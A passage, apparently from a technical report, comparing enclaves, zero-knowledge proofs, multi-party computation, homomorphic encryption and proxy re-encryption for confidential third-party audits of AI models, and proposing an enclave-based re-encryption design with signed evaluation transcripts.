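| Homomorphic encryption (SealCall) | The user's controller, which holds the secret key | No | The service to compute honestly, and the controller to prepare the data properly | The user can, but the auditor can't | 0.18 seconds for a simple score |

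When the evaluator has secret questions and the developer a secret model, an enclave is the best choice so far. It is the only one of these methods that outside evaluators have used on a major company's proprietary model. A zero-knowledge proof is better for someone who doesn't trust the hardware. Anyone can check the proof years later without access to the data, but for now the calculation has to be small. Multi-party computation suits several organisations that each hold part of the data and don't want any one of them to see all of it. Homomorphic encryption is useful when the checker should see nothing and a short calculation is enough.

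Proxy re-encryption is better than the other methods when an expert has to read the records, because all the others need a program that specifies in advance what to look for. An auditor who reads a transcript may notice a problem that no checks written before the audit would cover, such as a grader that counted a nearly complete attack as a failure. The auditor can do this with existing archives, but also learns the secrets they contain.

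This advantage is smaller compared with enclaves, because the parties can approve an enclave program that releases chosen transcripts to an auditor. But someone who breaks into an enclave that holds readable transcripts can read all of them, whereas breaking into a proxy yields only a re-encryption key, which can't decrypt the transcripts without an auditor's secret key.

### Combining re-encryption with an enclave

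An enclave could act as the proxy. The developer would check its attestation and send it the re-encryption key over an encrypted channel. The approved program would identify the 300 transcripts that the public random draw had selected, convert only their data keys and never release the re-encryption key. Each part exists, but nobody appears to have built this system.

This would guard against collusion between the proxy and an auditor, the main weakness of the 2005 scheme. As long as the hardware stayed secure, a dishonest operator could not give the auditor the re-encryption key or convert extra data keys for them. Ending an auditor's access would also be simpler, because the key would disappear when the enclave shut down and the operator would have no readable copy in its backups. The operator could still stop the audit by switching off the machine.

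The developer could instead put its own secret key in the enclave and have the program wrap the selected data keys directly for the auditor, without re-encryption. That would be simpler, but anyone who broke into the enclave could open the whole archive. With re-encryption, an intruder would also need an auditor's secret key.

A second enclave could produce the transcripts. It would run each test, sign a record linking the transcript to the model, wrap the data key in convertible form and then erase its copies of the transcript and the key. The approved program would choose the form, so the developer could not hide a bad result by wrapping its data key in owner-only form. An auditor could read a sampled transcript in full and check the signed record to confirm which model produced it.
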